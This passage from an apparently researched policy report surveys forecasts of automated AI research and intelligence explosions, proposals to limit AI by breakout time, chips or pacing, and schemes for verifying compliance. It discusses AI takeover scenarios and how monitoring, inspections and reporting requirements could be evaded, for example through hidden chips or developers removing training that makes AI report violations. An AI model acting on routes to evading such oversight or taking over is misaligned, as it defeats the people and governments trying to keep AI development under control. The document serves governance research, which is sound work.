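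| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Slightly under 50% chance of AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 | Judgment, if nobody slows development | Partial to full |

These are forecasts of when companies will substantially automate AI research in the normal course of business. A breakout estimate would be the time a company would need if it tried as hard as it could, for instance by moving chips from its customers to research, and that time might be considerably shorter.

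### How the extrapolations work

GovAI based its projection on METR's time horizons, which at first doubled roughly every seven months but have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continues, by mid-2028 models will complete tasks that take a person several months, as many AI research projects do.

This goes far beyond what anyone can measure today. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and METR says it can't use them to estimate longer horizons. Even below that limit, the estimates are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra says she guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval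 ranges from hardly any improvement on the model's predecessor to well past Cotra's forecast for December.

The type of task also makes a large difference. Redwood Research expected time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Many research projects are not easy to check. The mid-2028 date could therefore be too late for projects that are mostly programming and too early for those that depend on choosing the right question.

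Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's own record of how much research work AI does. GovAI reports that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is probably the most relevant public data on the step to substantial automation, but it covers only five months. The share might continue to climb quickly or level off when only the hardest tasks are left. The meaning of "leading" research is also unclear. If people at Anthropic are still choosing most of the projects in mid-2027, the company will still be at partial automation.

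Cotra's extrapolation starts from her estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive, as if each had ten days for every calendar day. Better AI would speed researchers up further, and they would then build the next improvement sooner. If this kept compounding, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. It also assumes that AI is the main cause of the current acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that the main cause was a new training method, there would be much less AI-driven speedup to compound.

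The AI Futures Project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. This is close to full automation. Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 | Progress stays at its recent pace and does not accelerate further |
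| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate, and the gains grow exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's automation record | Late 2027 | The trend continues, with no extra speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point of AI capability | July or December 2027 | The earlier date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought | Some time in 2027 | A software intelligence explosion is possible |
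| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 | The rest of the model is sound |

The earliest date comes from the method with the worst recent record. The group now infers an AI-driven speed-up of a factor of 1.7 from METR's report. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its full model gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance. Discarding the runs that don't match the new evidence makes the model consistent with it, but doesn't fix the model's original flaw, which the group could not identify. The forecast also moves later if the runs have to match the group's estimate of the slower pace in May 2026.

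### After full automation

Forecasts that continue past full automation depend on whether the feedback from AI-made improvements outweighs diminishing returns. In the usual model, the growth rate of software quality (A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is the amount of research labor. λ measures how much adding labor speeds up research, and β measures how much harder research becomes as software improves.

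The model assumes that once AI does all the research, the labor supply grows in proportion to software quality, so the outcome depends on λ divided by β. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, or r:

- If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce, and progress gradually slows.
- If r is exactly 1, the two cancel out, and progress continues at the same rate.
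- If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality arrives sooner than the last, for as long as r stays above 1.

GovAI reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If these values held and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling would take about 76% as long. GovAI assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

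The year and a half is the time between full automation and dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't indicate when substantial automation will arrive.

The uncertainty in r is also large. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of them the data are compatible with progress that fades. The data come from a period when computing power was also growing quickly, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, which GovAI says would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labor by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, a method that could err in either direction.

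*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of chips. The model doesn't require full automation. It measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the paper estimates that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. For the process to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to raise research effort by at least the same factor, or about 15% per point, compared with the paper's rough estimate of a 9% actual gain since coding agents appeared.

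On these figures the feedback is not yet strong enough, though the paper says it is getting stronger. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of its authors, wrote in a METR note on the July version that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 15% also depends on the paper's assumption that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress, and the gain per point would have to be higher than 15%.

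However, the 9% probably looks too low in light of METR's November report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that each gain in capability has added much more research labor than he expected. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely but that "it could still go either way", and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow or brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other useful work. They also describe growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress or no further improvement is possible. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast.

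Ord points out that most of these models treat improvement as continuous, although each generation of AI takes time to design and train, which he calls the generation time. In the simplest models with r above 1, progress reaches infinity on a particular date, which nobody expects to happen literally. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate steps, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Progress can still accelerate enormously if there is a minimum generation time.

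Ord thinks one plausible sequence begins with steady growth at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally levels off. It might level off well before any ultimate limit on intelligence, for instance because current types of chip or algorithm reach their limits. The difference between enormous and infinite acceleration probably doesn't matter much for a safety threshold, since dangerous capabilities could arrive early in either. Ord's suggestion that labs report their generation times is more useful, because those times help determine how much can change between safety tests.

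### What could slow it down

Other fields have seen diminishing returns to research, with agriculture, computer chips and drug development needing more and more researchers just to keep progress steady. Additional researchers also duplicate each other's work. But AI labor could grow much faster than human labor ever has. GovAI estimates that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years, an expansion that took the US research workforce seven decades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses an earlier study of returns to software research and says returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is "not conclusive".

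Computing power is the friction with the most direct data, but the data don't settle the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labor can substitute for chips. GovAI interprets the results to mean that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and AI might help them do it better.

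The recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, that limited computing power would keep extra research labor from helping much. Davidson reasons that training compute did not start growing faster, so if AI was the main cause of the acceleration, extra labor must be able to help a good deal. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of chips would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, but that can't be tested against Anthropic's experience so far.

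Data could run short sooner, since GovAI says the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly solved this in mathematics and coding by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change a training method and measure whether the new model is better. Biology may suit it less, because experiments are slower and more expensive. A company could therefore automate its AI research well before its models became dangerous in biology, which would lengthen the last of the three intervals for that danger.

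Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate for a long time. GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI could solve in hours or days. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think agents can now make research advances on their own, but only easy ones. If they are right, agents may contribute less than they do now once the easy advances are gone. GovAI cites a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But it says nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

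Adding more researchers is less helpful for avoiding long training runs. These can take three months or longer, and even a brilliant idea for the next model has to wait for the run to finish. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten training, and GovAI adds that developers can keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. There is no direct evidence on how much either method can reduce the delay. Ord doubts that the time between model generations can get anywhere near zero.

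### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and published the interviews in 2026. Twenty of the researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. They disagreed much more about how hard this would be. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome.

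Participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and mentioned data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would have no trouble producing ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

Participants gave several explanations for the split. People who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, which also have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. In academia, skepticism is part of the culture, and one participant said that anyone who raised these scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers also see unreleased models, which is a good reason to give their views more weight on how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to trust them on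 whether fundamental obstacles lie ahead.

The study was small. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Their answers are more than a year old. One participant said a tenfold boost to AI researchers would be a sign that AI could contribute meaningfully to frontier research, and Cotra now estimates a boost of about that size at Anthropic.

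They disagreed about red lines, which matters for any threshold. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger. Another participant called red lines the most trustworthy kind of supervisor but also the "dumbest possible" one. Some skeptics preferred mandatory reporting, partly because they expected any fixed limit to look silly a few years later. A limit based on time remaining could adapt as conditions changed, but it would depend on forecasts like these.

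### How far apart the estimates are

The AI Futures Project's full model forecasts AI that can replace human researchers as early as February 2027. In METR's simpler model, most simulated runs reach 99% automation by the early to mid 2030s. According to METR's *Notes*, the simpler model is based on the AI Futures Project's and has only eight parameters, so the forecasts probably don't differ because of rival theories of how AI progress works. METR's forecast was made nine months before the other, before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

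New evidence has repeatedly moved the dates by a year or more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had. In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have made most of this change months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described the acceleration. He may be right, but a regulator who had used the group's August forecast to set a limit would still have had to revise it in November.

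Estimates differ partly because they forecast different events. Mowshowitz lists several end points used in forecasts, including AI with particular abilities, humans losing the power to change course, and a visible AI takeover. He reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Neither prediction gives a date for substantial automation. Even when the end point is specific, people can disagree about whether it has been reached. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built its "automated research intern", but FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that this met the original goal, mainly because it was unclear whether the system counted as autonomous.

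Forecasters also disagree about whether the acceleration will keep growing. The AI Futures Project's simpler extrapolations mostly hold the recent trend steady and give dates of late 2027 or 2028, whereas Cotra lets the acceleration compound and gets superintelligence within a year. Small changes in the assumed rate of acceleration move the date a lot, and one year of data from one company is not enough to determine which rate is right.

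The November forecasts agree more closely than the earlier ones did, but they are far from independent. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both rely heavily on METR's report, and Todd and one of the AI Futures Project's methods extrapolate the same Anthropic automation data. If Anthropic's benchmarks exaggerate its progress, or if AI caused much less of the speed-up than METR thinks, most of these dates would be too early.

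## Who has proposed limits based on time remaining?

The September 2026 LessWrong essay on AI breakout time is the most direct attempt to turn an estimate of time remaining into a rule. Its author wanted a way to enforce a pause in frontier AI development. The author rushed to publish it before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, and warned that parts of it were underspecified.

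The proposal would limit AI to a level from which a skilled team with plenty of resources would still need two to three years to build dangerous AI. The author wants only one year, to give slow institutions time to react, and the rest is an allowance for error. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. New evidence has repeatedly moved published forecasts by a year or more, so a large allowance seems reasonable. But a target of two years might not be enough, because the same proportional error would leave only eight months.

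These figures are judgments. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary and supports it partly by noting that many organizations hold top-level meetings once a year. The essay doesn't estimate how long it would take to detect a violation or respond to one.

Meeting the target would also require more than a freeze. The author thinks full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so today's best models may already be past the limit. On gut instinct, the author would destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Even this would not set a violator back very far, because anyone can download the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are only six to eight months behind the leaders. Most of the extra time would probably have to come from limiting chips.

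### Trading models against chips

The essay treats the permitted model and the permitted number of chips as partly interchangeable. For example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. A regulator could then choose whichever limit did less economic damage or was easier to enforce.

The principle is sound, since a violator with fewer chips would make slower progress from the same model. But the factor of two is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists about 400 questions for future research. One is how long it would take to reach a particular AI capability from different starting points.

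The limit would also tighten when circumstances changed. Suppose the best permitted model is 20% more powerful than the one before it, and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority overseeing the pause should then strongly consider ordering the best model destroyed and lowering the limit to its predecessor's level. If someone instead released the weights of a model above the limit, nobody could recall them, so the authority would reduce the number of chips any one organization could hold.

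MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), deals with steady improvement in algorithms as well as sudden leaks. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors needed to monitor would shrink by two-thirds each year, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. The draft would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, as the LessWrong essay proposes.

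More chips can shorten breakout time even if algorithms don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. One country starts six months behind. If it began cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival, because it could learn less from that rival as the gap closed. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The visible gap between the countries would be the same in each case. Monitoring that took ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

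Gan also calculates when the pause would stop being worth its cost. If monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of *m* times per month, the chance of catching a violator within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating, so *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. As the time available (*w*) shrinks, *m* has to rise, but neither country will pay for a rate above about 0.056 per month. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile when the time available falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

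These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. A 32% chance of detection would be far too low for a safety limit, because a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. The more general result is that a fixed detection standard becomes inadequate if computing power keeps growing. The LessWrong essay's cap on chips would largely solve this problem, though better algorithms could still shorten the time.

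### Which should grow first, chips or software?

Plan A, a prominent proposal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, takes nearly the opposite approach to chips. It would let computing power keep growing but tightly limit software progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends the deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies in several countries making slow progress over perhaps a decade.

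In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that the extra chips would make any later breakout much faster. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

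Plan A proposes that the United States and China each keep their data centers where the other can destroy them. Davidson doubts that a government would actually do so, because the destruction would be enormously expensive and the violator might already have copied its best models elsewhere. He leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. If this turned out to be a mistake, governments could easily add chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

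*Additional research for Plan A* replies that better algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't, so letting legitimate projects grow by adding chips keeps them ahead of the secret ones. This is a good argument when the threat is sneak-out, but if one of the governments in the deal breaks it openly, the same chips help the violator. The LessWrong essay doesn't specify which kind of violator its two to three years should cover, and the best mix of limits depends on that.

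Starting the deal early would also help against secret projects. In a separate comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors writes that these projects would be much more worrying if the deal began once AI had automated coding. The Plan A scenario begins a year before that point, and the author adds that starting significantly earlier would be even better.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses lead time more narrowly, to decide how much notice a country should give before leaving a treaty. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data center to house them. The treaty's members would need to be free to resume development before the data center is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so Finke recommends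 four months' notice. This figure is easier to check than a forecast of AI research because it comes from a construction record, but it would need revising if construction got faster.

### A warning based on pace

Davidson (2025) proposed a limit for companies that doesn't require predicting a date. He called the paper, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a rough research note. It sets the danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would halve every four. Davidson thought this would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks, and that progress could become much faster soon afterwards.

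The warning comes when a company doubles the old pace of software progress, such as by making three years' worth in 18 months, and AI is plausibly the cause. In this example, training requirements would have fallen eightfold. The company should then pause unless it already has strong safeguards, including outside approval for the most important decisions and security that could stop a government from stealing its models. The buffer is the difference between two and three times the old pace, so the company doesn't need to know when it will reach the danger level.

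However, the length of this buffer in months depends on how quickly progress accelerates. Davidson recognized that a sudden acceleration could leave almost no time between the two levels, so he added a second warning based on tests. A company might give its AI ten research tasks and treat the ability to do five of them without help as a reason to pause. It could then let a few employees use the model in a trial to find out how much it sped them up. The tests don't have to predict the speed-up accurately, as long as they are easy enough that a dangerous model would be very unlikely to fail them.

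Averaging progress over 18 months adds another delay. If progress is accelerating steadily, the current pace will be well above double by the time the average reaches double. Davidson chose the long period so that a brief run of good luck wouldn't trigger a pause. If AI is very likely the cause of the speedup, he would accept one year's progress in six months as the trigger instead, which seems the better test when progress is changing quickly.

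Cotra inferred from METR's November report that Anthropic's algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before. If she is right, Anthropic is already somewhere between Davidson's warning and his danger level. The comparison is rough, because METR's earlier period was 2024–25 rather than 2020–23. But it shows that the buffer might provide little time, since Davidson published the note only 20 months before METR's report.

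### Pacing without a deadline

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not say what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed a definition in a 2026 report. Under this proposal, the government would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, which could include helping more people use existing AI, making automated research safer, or strengthening society's defenses against new AI capabilities.

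This is much milder than a halt. The institute says that AI might still improve much faster than today under its version of pacing. It does not think the present level of automation justifies acting. It leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main center for testing AI, which would develop them with advice from companies and outside experts. The guidelines would also include an advance plan for the reallocation, including how to keep the companies commercially viable.

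CAISI would not need to forecast when a danger would arrive, because the trigger is a kind of automation. But it would need some idea of how quickly danger could follow that automation, or it might set the threshold too late for reallocation to help. The institute asks how much time policymakers would have to make a decision if progress remained exponential.

It also uses lead time when it discusses cyber defense. Chinese and open-weight models have trailed the frontier by around eight months, and the institute expected Chinese organizations to have widely deployable models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It estimated that the United States had around four months to prepare. Such a deadline may be more reliable than a forecast of substantial automation, since Mythos already exists and only the time others will take to match it is uncertain.

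The institute wants to extend the US lead to gain more time. Fist and Khan published a shorter version of the argument on the blog Noahpinion, and a reader objected that extending the lead contradicts pacing because it seems to require American companies to keep advancing. The objection is partly right. Export controls and better security could provide more time without faster American research, because they slow competitors or stop them from copying. But the institute also recommends more electricity and data centers in the United States, which could speed up the research it wants to be able to pace.

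### The cost of a wrong estimate

The three proposals need different information and the agreement of different people.

| Proposal | What someone has to know | Who has to agree | If danger is nearer than expected | If danger is further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong essay | Time to danger for each mix of models and chips, and time to stop a violator | The United States and China above all | A violator could succeed before anyone stops it | Governments destroy useful models and restrict chips unnecessarily |
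| Davidson | How fast a company's software is improving, and whether AI is the cause | Each company | The company reaches the danger level without adequate safeguards | The company pays for strong safeguards early, or pauses and loses ground |
| Institute for Progress | Which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and which companies do them | The US government and AI companies, then other countries | Companies move resources too late | Frontier research slows, but the chips and staff still do useful work |

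Davidson's proposal is the easiest to start, because one company could adopt it alone. This is also its main weakness, since a cautious company might pause while others continued. He would therefore let a company exceed his limit on how fast it may improve its AI if obeying the limit would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, several companies might claim this exception at once.

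The LessWrong author is willing to destroy some models unnecessarily for the sake of caution. That choice makes sense if a successful violation could cause a catastrophe, since developers could train the lost models again. But people around the world use some of these models, and the economic cost of destroying them would give governments a strong reason to reject or abandon the limit.

The Institute for Progress worries more about slowing down, which could delay new medicines and economic growth. It also warns that waiting too long could lead frightened politicians to adopt crude measures, such as a ban on new data centers. Its own proposal, moving some chips and staff to other work, would do less harm if the alarm is false, so a government could use it earlier. But it might not be enough if the danger is real.

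Pausing too early has another drawback if chips keep accumulating. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a developer would resume with more computing power and pass later milestones faster than if it had never paused. In the paper's model, this can reduce total risk because the developer spends less time at each dangerous level. But faster progress after a pause is a serious disadvantage for a limit meant to preserve time to respond.

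## Could outsiders detect a rush to automate AI research in time to act?

A limit that leaves two years to respond does little good if other governments need most of that time to notice a violation. Automated research could be easy to miss because nearly all of it would happen on computers inside companies. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company, where they suddenly have a very large impact.

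A government can order companies on its own territory to report what they are doing, but it needs spies or an agreement that lets inspectors in to learn about companies abroad. Most published verification schemes are designed for agreements between rival governments, especially the United States and China, so they assume that either side might cheat.

### What anyone can see already

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covers 75 large sites in North America, Europe and Asia, with satellite images, a construction timeline and estimates of power and computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images, alongside other methods, to independently check what companies publish. New chips are also fairly easy to trace because one company, TSMC, makes about 90%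 of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

This information shows how much computing power a company has but not how the company uses it. From above, a data center that answers questions for the public looks much like one that runs thousands of AI researchers. Testing a company's public products doesn't help much either, since the company may keep its best model for its own use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if a developer used a powerful model only internally, for example for AI research, the model's wider economic or scientific effects could appear late.

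### What inspectors would check

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. MIRI set the limits this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

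Limits on training would detect a company building a much larger model, but they are less suited to detecting one that automates its research. Automated research would mostly involve many copies of an existing model running experiments that might each be small. The draft lets people keep using today's models, and the first step in its monitoring is to determine whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. Its restrictions on research therefore matter more here, and inspectors would enforce them partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

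According to Baker and colleagues, a complete verification scheme must establish that companies' reports about their large-scale computing are true, that the reported activity follows the rules, that known data centers are not doing unreported large-scale work, and that there are no large hidden data centers. A scheme is only as good as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected.

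They describe six ways to do all this. Three use technology: security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle work alone, but several together would be harder to defeat.

Methods that rely on people to reveal violations work because developing frontier AI has taken many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government that wanted to break an agreement would have to keep many such people quiet. But automation could reduce the number of people who know about the work, which would weaken this kind of check as the danger grew. Baker and colleagues reply that executives, data center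 staff and people overseeing the AI would probably remain. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though developers could remove that training.

Another reason to watch for substantial automation instead of waiting for full automation is that employees would still be there to tell an inspector how much of the research they had handed over to AI.

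Checking the internal use of models is harder, because companies and governments will not show rivals their code. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way around this:

1. As a data center works, its equipment produces short strings called cryptographic commitments. Each one fixes a record of the code and data without revealing them.
2. The company later sends the actual code and data to a neutral data center that both sides have built, inspected and guarded.
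3. The commitments prove that this is the same material the company used.
4. Programs at the neutral site test the material against the agreed rules, and only the result leaves the building.

A test like this might show whether people or AI systems designed a company's experiments. Someone would first have to turn "substantial automation" into a rule that a program can check. Baker and colleagues call writing effective technical rules a critical unsolved problem, even for simpler goals.

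### Plan A and the chips nobody finds

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, includes the most specific estimate of how much computing power governments could locate. The United States and China could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. Under the plan, the two countries would move the chips to licensed sites where each could audit the other, and inspectors at chip factories would make sure new chips went there too.

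The plan assumes that a cheating government hides the other 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave the government a decisive advantage. If this is right, the warning margin for sneak-out would be very large, and inspectors could miss some chips without much harm.

That estimate doesn't apply if a government openly breaks the deal. Davidson thought an intelligence explosion might take only two weeks in that case. Inspectors would notice quickly, perhaps within hours if the government threw them out, but knowing where 98.5% of the chips are would do little to slow the government down.

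The protection also weakens as chips and algorithms improve. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once dangerous AI can run on the kind of hardware a university owns. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that verification can hold back a given capability forever, but they think it should give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and build defenses before those capabilities spread.

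In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that Plan A can work without trust, because each country would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He also notes that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The 98.5% is best read as an estimate of what two determined governments could do after much more preparation than anyone has made.

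### Which methods are ready?

The simplest checks could begin as soon as governments let inspectors into data centers. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. The more informative checks need equipment that engineers have not yet built or properly tested.

| Check | State of the method | Published timetable |
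|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching them with cameras | Available, given access to the data centers | Immediate |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Available, but reliability is uncertain | Short notice, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Devices and sensors placed outside the chips | Technical problems remain | Perhaps several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues |
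| Monitoring equipment for Plan A's licensed sites | In development | One to two years, according to *Introducing Plan A* |
| New security features inside chips | Need new chip designs | Several years before enough chips have them, according to Harack and colleagues |
| A full scheme for rules on data center computing | Not possible today | A few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

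Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months for outside devices is a best case. Baker and colleagues say that precise checks might need a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One device for each rack of computers would be much cheaper but would leave more room for error. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a test on secret data without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

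The neutral data center is another weak point. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but there is no publicly known robust solution to the security problems. They say the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether anyone can build such a site.

Harack and colleagues give their most discouraging ratings to the kind of agreement closest to a breakout alarm, in which governments prepare to detect and respond to AI emergencies. They think nobody could verify the computing side of such an agreement today, and they rate the chance of doing so after five years of serious effort as only "maybe". For ordinary rules on data center computing, their five-year rating is "yes".

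These timetables look slow next to recent forecasts. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, and the monitoring equipment for its own plan would take one to two years to prepare. If both estimates are right, the equipment could arrive after the change it is meant to detect. Funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one important family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for this general kind of hardware.

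Even if the monitoring equipment worked, someone would still have to decide how often to use it. The IAEA has timeliness goals for detecting a diversion of nuclear material, but Baker and colleagues leave the frequency of AI checks to whoever designs the agreement. Harack and colleagues say governments would have to negotiate the delay between an activity and its verification, because a longer delay protects secrets better. A longer delay also leaves less time to respond. If inspectors examined records six months late, for example, a developer with a breakout time of a year might be halfway to the dangerous level before the inspectors saw any sign of it.

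### Few outward signs, and easily misread

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the strongest case against relying on observation. It criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which the United States and China would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that got too close. The threat works only if each country knows how close the other is.

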